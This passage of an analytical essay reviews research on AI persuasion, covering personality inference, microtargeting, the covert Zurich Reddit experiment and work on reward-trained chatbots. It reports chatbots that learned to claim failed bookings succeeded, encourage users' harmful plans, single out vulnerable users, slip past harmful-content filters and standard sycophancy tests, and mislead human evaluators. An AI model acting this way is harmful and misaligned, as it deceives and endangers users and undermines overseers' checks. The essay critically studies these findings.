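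The correlation may be less informative than it looks. If George and colleagues measured susceptibility as the change from baseline, the baseline is part of both quantities they compared. Even if everyone ended up at a random value unrelated to where they started, people with low baselines would show the largest increases, and a graph of change against baseline would have a slope of −1. They report a slope of −0.86. They would need to show that the baseline predicts something measured separately, such as how often a person later chooses the target.

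Their two published summaries also interpret the same figures differently. One describes adversaries as altering specific parts of a person's decision-making and leaving others intact. In the other, George and colleagues write that adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape". The unchanged fixed points for rewards fit the first description better. The analysis gives reason to expect that some people are much easier to steer than others, but researchers can't yet use it to identify those people reliably.

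### Why the results may not carry over

People in these experiments knew almost nothing about the two squares except what the computer showed them. They had no prior opinion, no one to ask, and no way to look up which square paid better. They therefore had little information for the checks Mercier describes, on whether a claim is plausible and whether its source can be trusted. Someone considering a loan, by contrast, can compare the rate with another lender's, and will find out what the loan costs regardless of what the chatbot shows them.

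The adversary also controlled every reward. A lender's chatbot doesn't, but some products come close. A mobile game controls when players win, a shopping app controls when discounts appear, and a social media feed controls when users see the next interesting post. The adversary had to give each option the same number of rewards, but the companies behind these products have an easier job because they can make the option they prefer more rewarding.

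The stakes were also very low, and people with only a few cents to lose have little reason to keep checking the other option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 on the same scale, which measures effects against the normal variation between people. The researchers think RaCaS would probably be weaker outside the laboratory, but that they could improve it.

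A learner model's predictions, like a reward model's, become unreliable in situations unlike those in its data, and an adversary that gets better at steering the model is more likely to create such situations. This may be one reason the adversary did better against the learner model than against people, though Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants could also explain the gap.

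As a remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the data from testing an adversary on people, refitting the learner model and training the adversary again. They expect that repeating this would often produce the desired behaviour, but they didn't test it. A company with a popular app could repeat the cycle every week, as long as the behaviour it wanted showed up quickly in its records.

This method would be much harder to apply to conversation. In the two-option task, the adversary had only four possible moves each turn: it could reward both squares, neither, only the first, or only the second. A chatbot can write almost anything, so its learner model would have to predict how people react to sentences nobody has written before. Centaur and other language models can at least process such sentences. But Li and Ji's simulated people didn't reliably act differently when a message was changed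 to argue the opposite, so a chatbot could become very good at selling loans to them without getting any better at selling loans to real people.

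## Does knowing the individual make influence stronger?

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries learned mostly from other people's choices. A platform or chatbot may also have a lot of information about the person it is trying to influence, such as their age, politics, worries and past purchases. Rosenberg expects this information to make AI much more persuasive, while Simon and Altay doubt that it helps much. For personalisation to work, a system has to infer accurately what someone is like, then find a message that works better on that person than one written for everybody.

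### Inferring personality from Likes

Most research on this uses the Big Five, personality traits that psychologists measure with questionnaires. The traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low).

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tried to predict people's characteristics from their Facebook Likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that they began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,000 Likes, with a 1 for everything the user had liked. They used singular value decomposition, which finds Likes that tend to go together, to replace the 55,000 columns with 100 scores per user, and then predicted users' characteristics from those scores. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who liked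 the television series Battlestar Galactica were likely to be introverts, and people who liked Lady Gaga were likely to be extraverts.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Wu Youyou later compared a computer's judgements with those of people who knew the user. With 10 Likes the computer was more accurate than a coworker, and with 70, more accurate than a close friend. With 300 it could be more accurate than the user's spouse, according to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*.

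These comparisons became famous, but such predictions are usually far from exact. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between predicted and measured traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. It is easier to see what this means by asking how often a system could correctly guess whether someone is above or below average. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the answer is

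1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.40 this is 63%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, could predict Americans' incomes about equally well from their Likes and posts, with a correlation of up to 0.43. A lender would find that useful for sorting a million people, but it would often be wrong about any one of them.

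### Inferring personality from posts

Language models have made these predictions much easier because they can rate someone's personality from ordinary text without special training. Peters and Matz tested this in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), using data from 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's last 200 posts in batches of 20 and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait.

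The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own answers, about the same as for systems trained specifically for the task. The models came close to their best accuracy with far fewer than 200 posts. The posts averaged 17 words, so a batch of 20 was about 340 words, which someone could easily type in one conversation with a chatbot.

For 68 of these people, Peters and Matz also had ratings from a Facebook friend. The friends' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.30 with people's own answers, so the models were about as accurate as a friend, but neither was very accurate. The friends' ratings may have been less precise because they came from a short questionnaire.

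Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even after averaging both models' personality ratings over both years, the correlations with users' own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which probably explains part of the error.

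The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, much more strongly than with people's own answers. The models may have shared stereotypes. In Peters and Matz's study, for instance, both GPT models rated women as more extraverted than men, although women's own answers showed no such difference.

### Simulating a particular person

A researcher can learn more about someone by interviewing them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's interview transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person.

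People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later. On a long-running US social survey, the simulated copies matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, a copy that got 68% right would score 85%. Copies based only on demographic details, such as age and political views, scored about 71%.

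A chatbot that has talked to someone for months may hold far more text about them than a two-hour interview produces, which could be enough to build a fairly good copy of them. But Park and colleagues didn't test whether practising an argument on a copy makes it more persuasive to the real person. Li and Ji's results give some reason to doubt that it does, because their simulated people became more realistic without becoming more useful for predicting what would change anyone's behaviour.

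### Matching messages to personality

Psychological targeting, or fitting messages to people's inferred traits, became famous through Cambridge Analytica. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) write in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that the firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. But they add that researchers have struggled to establish whether such political targeting works.

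Commercial advertising provides better evidence. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) describes three field experiments in which Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed tailored ads to more than 3.5 million people. Ads that matched people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't match or weren't personalised. These increases are valuable to a company, but they are relative, and very few people buy something after seeing an online ad. If 2 people in 10,000 would normally buy, a 50% increase means that 3 do.

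In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write messages matched to people's personalities. They asked GPT-3 for one iPhone ad aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and did the same for three other traits. Participants' openness, conscientiousness and extraversion predicted which ad in each pair they preferred, but their agreeableness didn't. In a larger test with 471 people, the results were similar but mostly weaker. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities didn't significantly change the results.

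*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage for political ads tailored to personality. But both teams relied heavily on people's ratings of the messages. Someone can find one ad more appealing than another without being more likely to buy the phone or change their vote.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured whether debates changed people's minds. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from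 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two kinds of opponent did equally well (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). Without the details, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people. Having the details did not measurably help human opponents.

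Salvi and colleagues' experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat human debaters, but it was too small to show how much the details contributed. Many people took the result to mean that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive. To show that, GPT-4 with the details has to beat GPT-4 without them, and the original paper reported that it did (P = 0.04). In September, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this second result because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The details raised the odds of persuasion by an estimated 48.7%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

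### When tailoring barely helps

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger experiment, with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people got the best message it could write for a general audience, and others got one tailored to up to nine facts about them, such as their age and party. A third group got messages tailored to facts that weren't true of them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

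| Issue | General message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the difference between tailored and general messages was small enough to be due to chance. On the topics of China and NATO, the general message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't reliably help either.

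Some researchers thought that personalisation might do better in conversation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised this possibility, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested it in experiments with 76,977 British adults. They tried three ways of using personal information:

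- They put the participant's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model to use all of this information to pick the most persuasive reply.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, so a conversation that would otherwise have moved someone 8.5 points on a 100-point scale moved them about 8.9. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The experiments were large enough for the researchers to be fairly confident that the benefit was real but small.

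### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what the system knew. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no effect from personalisation, because they had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this argument puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and real campaigns have this information. They agreed that their experiment didn't prove AI personalisation useless. In the later British experiments, the models could read people's own reasons for their opinions, and the benefit of personalisation was still small, which answers part of the criticism.

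Better psychological information would have to come from somewhere, and the inferences are a weak link. In Matz and colleagues' larger test, people's extraversion scores predicted their preference between the two iPhone ads with a strength of 0.29, roughly equivalent to a correlation. The scores came from a questionnaire. GPT-4's guesses about Facebook users' extraversion had a correlation of 0.32 with such scores. If a guess is related to someone's taste in ads only through their actual extraversion, the correlation between the guess and the preference is about

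0.29 × 0.32 = 0.09

A company using the questionnaire could correctly predict about 59% of the time whether someone likes the extravert's ad more than the average person does. This falls to about 53% if the company uses GPT-4's guesses instead.

The models may also have made poor use of the personal details they were given. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may oversimplify groups such as Democrats, so that its tailored messages sound stereotyped. This can't be the whole explanation, because training models to use personal information didn't produce large gains in Britain.

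The choice of comparison probably matters more. Matz and colleagues asked people to choose between an ad that suited their personality and one written for the opposite personality. An ad can win this comparison because the other one puts people off. In Hackenburg and Margetts's results, correctly tailored messages moved people 1.7 points more than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points less than general ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. A lender that compared only the two tailored versions might wrongly conclude that it should tailor its messages.

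Even without a profile, a chatbot learns about a person from what they write in conversation. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had older language models reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models received only the post but often adapted their tone to it, and GPT-3.5 did so more than the human replies that had changed the poster's mind. The British participants talked to the chatbot for nine minutes on average, long enough to raise their own objections. So these experiments measured how much a profile adds to a conversation, which may be much less than the conversation reveals.

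None of these experiments gave a chatbot a record of which approaches had worked on a person before, which is the kind of record that worries Rosenberg. They also mostly involved politics and shopping, where a person's fears and shame may not matter much. The results are good evidence that basic facts about people do little to make political arguments more persuasive, but weaker evidence about how strongly a lender's chatbot could influence a borrower it has talked with for a year.

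### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalisation on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Dönmez and Falenska studied. A user who posts an opinion there can award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case, the system wrote 16 drafts, a language model picked the best by comparing them in pairs, and an account posted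 it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% |

Personalised replies did slightly better than generic ones, but the researchers had only 478 posts, about 160 in each group. With so few, a gap of up to about 8 points in either direction could easily be chance. To reliably detect a real difference of 1.2 points, they would have needed about 15,000 posts in each group.

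The comparison with human comments is also less fair than it looks. The AI's replies were the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes every direct reply, even low-effort ones. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posts had since been deleted. A delta shows only that someone said an argument had changed their view, on a forum where people come to have their views challenged. The change may not have lasted, and the same reply might not work on someone who hadn't asked to be challenged.

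The replies also used more than argument to win people over. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed moderators to release them, and reported that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. These claims were deceptive, because an AI has no profession or past. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as studies or laws. Most mixed disagreement with some concession to the other person.

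Jaidka and Ahmed also classified 46% of the comments as targeting identity, but this category seems broad, since one of their examples refers to teenagers in general. The released comments don't indicate which of the three methods produced them, so the analysis can't show whether personalised replies used different tactics. They also didn't test which tactics earned deltas. They compared the comments with earlier research on human comments rather than with human replies to the same posts. They used a language model to classify the comments, though people checked samples of its work.

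The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. Users had not consented to take part or have an AI profile them, and the forum bans undisclosed AI accounts. Many people particularly objected to the false identities. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

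Jaidka and Ahmed argue that individual consent isn't enough to protect an online community, because such an experiment also damages other members' trust that they are talking to people. They suggest that researchers consult communities first, disclose when AI writes a comment, and never have it impersonate someone. Telling users beforehand would have changed what the Zurich experiment measured, which is a real problem for researchers but doesn't give them a right to deceive people.

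### Advertising based on chats

Companies already use conversations with chatbots to target advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads they see on its platforms. Someone who talks to Meta's AI about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. OpenAI also uses the current ChatGPT conversation to choose ads.

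This kind of targeting doesn't require knowing anyone's personality. A user who asks how to cover overdue rent has already told the company what they need. A lender can show them the same loan ad it shows everyone else, but when they are unusually likely to accept. Meta's examples of excluded topics don't include money trouble.

The small gains from tailored messages are therefore a poor measure of how valuable personal data is to an advertiser. An advertiser can also gain by choosing whom to approach, as Working America's canvassers did, and a conversation also shows when to approach them. Chatbots may learn to choose their targets too. In simulations, some chatbots trained on user feedback learned to single out vulnerable users.

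## Does training on users' reactions teach manipulation?

Chatbots usually go through safety training before release, which might stop them from manipulating people even when doing so would earn better ratings. The simulations that support the incentive view couldn't test this, because they used simple games and recommender systems. Researchers have since trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users, and companies have used the reactions of real ones.

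### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training. A language model simulated all the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 from each user's point of view.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 130,000 situations to start the conversations. In each round of training, the chatbot responded to a new batch of them. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They adjusted the chatbot to write more like the well-rated replies and less like the badly rated ones, then repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization,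 suits user feedback because it doesn't need two competing answers to the same prompt, and people normally rate one reply at a time.

The researchers tried four settings. In the first, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drug use or violent urges, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy and selling it. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and suggested how to stop anyone noticing.

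In the second setting, users asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead asked whether they really wanted to go, citing the weather in New York, for example, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

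In the third setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A separate model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

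In the fourth setting, politics, the chatbot already tended to agree with users before training. During training, it learned to infer their views from their questions and agree strongly, even with extreme opinions.

A chatbot deceives a user if it tells them that a failed booking succeeded. It manipulates them if it talks them out of the trip to avoid a bad rating, because its aim is hidden. Agreeing with every political opinion they express is sycophancy.

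These results weren't inevitable, even with users who rewarded bad behaviour, because the training could only reinforce replies that the chatbot happened to produce. At first the chatbot almost never produced harmful replies except in the third setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. In some cases it spread to situations outside the training. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on harmful acts also lied about bookings.

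### Targeting a small minority

In those experiments, every user gave high ratings to harmful replies. Williams and colleagues recognised that this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer sound advice, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly.

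An invented example shows why this strategy scores highest. Suppose honest replies earn an average score of 0.7 from ordinary users and 0.3 from the vulnerable 2%, while manipulative replies earn 0.2 from ordinary users and 0.9 from vulnerable ones.

| Strategy | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
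| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.704 |

The last figure is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9. Manipulating everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but manipulating only vulnerable users scores slightly higher than honesty. If each score is the share of users who give a thumbs up, an A/B test with about 23,000 people in each group could reliably detect the improvement. A company could easily run such a test and release the manipulative version because it scored higher. The average wouldn't show that the whole gain came from 2% of users.

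The strategy works only if the chatbot can tell who is vulnerable. Let q be the probability that a particular user is. With the scores above, manipulating that user pays if

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 0.45. If only 2% of all users are vulnerable, it takes strong evidence to raise q that far. A clue would have to be about 41 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest.

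A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear clue, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious ones, with vulnerable users making up half of the total. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot quickly learned that people who liked red rewarded harmful replies. In another, the chatbot started with identical information about both groups, so it could tell them apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

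That accuracy is good enough when half of users are vulnerable, but not when 2% are. At 2%, the chatbot in the invented example would gain 0.009 from the vulnerable users and lose 0.098 from the others, so it would do better to be honest with everyone. The 2% result therefore probably depends on the chatbot having clear information about each user, which it might have if it remembers months of conversations.

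### Filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. The filter missed much of this subtler steering, even though the researchers had given it full access to the error messages and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

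In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to produce them, even though it had trained only on borderline replies that the filter classified as harmless. This is possibly because users gave the more harmful of these replies higher ratings, which trained the chatbot to give more harmful replies. If so, a company can't make this kind of training safe just by deleting the worst examples.

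Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. One sycophancy test measures whether a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user adds a comment such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Another measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution is kinder when the user claims to have written it. The chatbots' scores often barely changed after training. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. Adding the safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores but left most of its harmful behaviour in place.

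The tests probably missed the targeting of vulnerable users because nothing in them suggested that the user was vulnerable. To find it, a company would have to examine conversations like the ones it trained on, which outsiders usually can't see.

The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, and pressed it to explain its motives. With a simulated user addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, it argued that its harmful advice was good for the user. If this text reflects how the model chose its reply, it is evidence of something like intent, meaning that the model planned how to affect a person. But models' written reasoning doesn't always match how they reach an answer, and the researchers' instructions strongly encouraged the chatbot to come up with motives.

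### What depends on the simulation

Safety training didn't stop the chatbots in these experiments from learning to manipulate when manipulation earned better ratings. The experiments can't show how often chatbots would manipulate real people, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward.

Some of Williams and colleagues' assumptions are easier to accept than others. A real person who can't see a booking error may well prefer a false confirmation to bad news, at least until they discover the error. But real booking tools usually work, and a first cigarette doesn't reliably lead to a good experience. The researchers accept that these parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that a chatbot could learn from even a small minority of users with such reactions. They didn't train on real users because it would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

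The researchers also trained mostly on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective over long conversations, but their results can't confirm this.

### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition makes AI less honest. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message and commented on them. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions and, in one method, to also predict the audience's comments. They instructed the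 models to stay truthful.

The table shows results for the method that used comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresented products in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
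| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. For example, it gives the rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, as a 188.6% increase. It also pairs the gain in votes for one model, Llama, with the increase in election disinformation for another, Qwen.

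The false claims were often small. For example, one pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers couldn't find out that this was invented, but real customers might return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish false claims in ways their simulation left out.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Training still made the models more persuasive to this audience and still increased misrepresentation and populist language. But on average, election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts fell slightly. At least some of the original increases therefore depended on how the simulated people were described.

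El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. So a model can learn what appeals to people by training on simulated customers, at least for short product descriptions.

The increase in flagged dishonesty is far too small to explain why people preferred the trained version. Training raised the share of flagged sales pitches by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the trained version had a six-point advantage. Most of that advantage must have come from things the checker didn't flag, which could include better writing but also vague exaggerations such as "high-quality materials".

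### Convincing people of wrong answers

Paid evaluators can also reward a model for the wrong thing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training a chatbot against a reward model.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In a second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking programs also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

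The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. After the models were trained, the evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly any more accurate. The evaluators also became much more likely to accept wrong answers.

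| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. After training, the programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they didn't miss these errors through lack of effort.

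Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). Micah Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiments, so he had no obvious reason to want the results to fail.

The code had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. The model could therefore earn a higher reward by arguing more convincingly, but had little chance of earning one by finding the right answer. Wen told the critics that the reward models' limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole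 passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

They then repeated the training that used general preferences, with a newer Llama model, the full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result must also have depended on something besides the missing information. They had limited computing power and didn't repeat the other question-answering experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with people.

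The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. But the study can't establish that this happens when a model has the information it needs. The finding may be most relevant to questions that are too hard for a chatbot, where a convincing wrong answer is the best it can do.

### Chai's chatbots and real users

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour to make these chatbots more engaging.

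The researchers began with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels. They then built a reward model from records of users' conversations, without paying annotators. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message after it. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

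Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on new users for 30 days, and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

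These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase means about 13 would be. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so longer conversations don't necessarily make users more likely to return.

The experiments also provide a rare measurement of how much additional data about people helps. Each tenfold increase in the number of recorded replies used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length. The benefit hadn't levelled off at 24 million records, which gives some support to the advantage view. But each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as much data.

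Irvine and colleagues didn't measure manipulation or users' wellbeing. People may have talked for longer because the replies were more entertaining, or because the reward model removed dull or confused ones. The company also used the rewards only to choose among replies the chatbot would already write, not to retrain it. This gave the chatbot less opportunity to develop new tactics than the repeated training that Williams and colleagues used.

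Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something extremely harmful happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. The researchers suggest that training for engagement could have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. A model trained on fiction might write such replies even if it were never rewarded for engagement.

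### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest example from a major product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In the explanation that Willison quotes, OpenAI said the update's extra reward for good user ratings was often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

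Suppose a reply's total reward is its main score plus its user feedback score multiplied by a weight, w. An honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.6, while a flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the honest reply gets the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. If w is 1, the flattering reply does, 1.5 to 1.4, because its lead in user feedback now outweighs the honest reply's unchanged lead on the main score.

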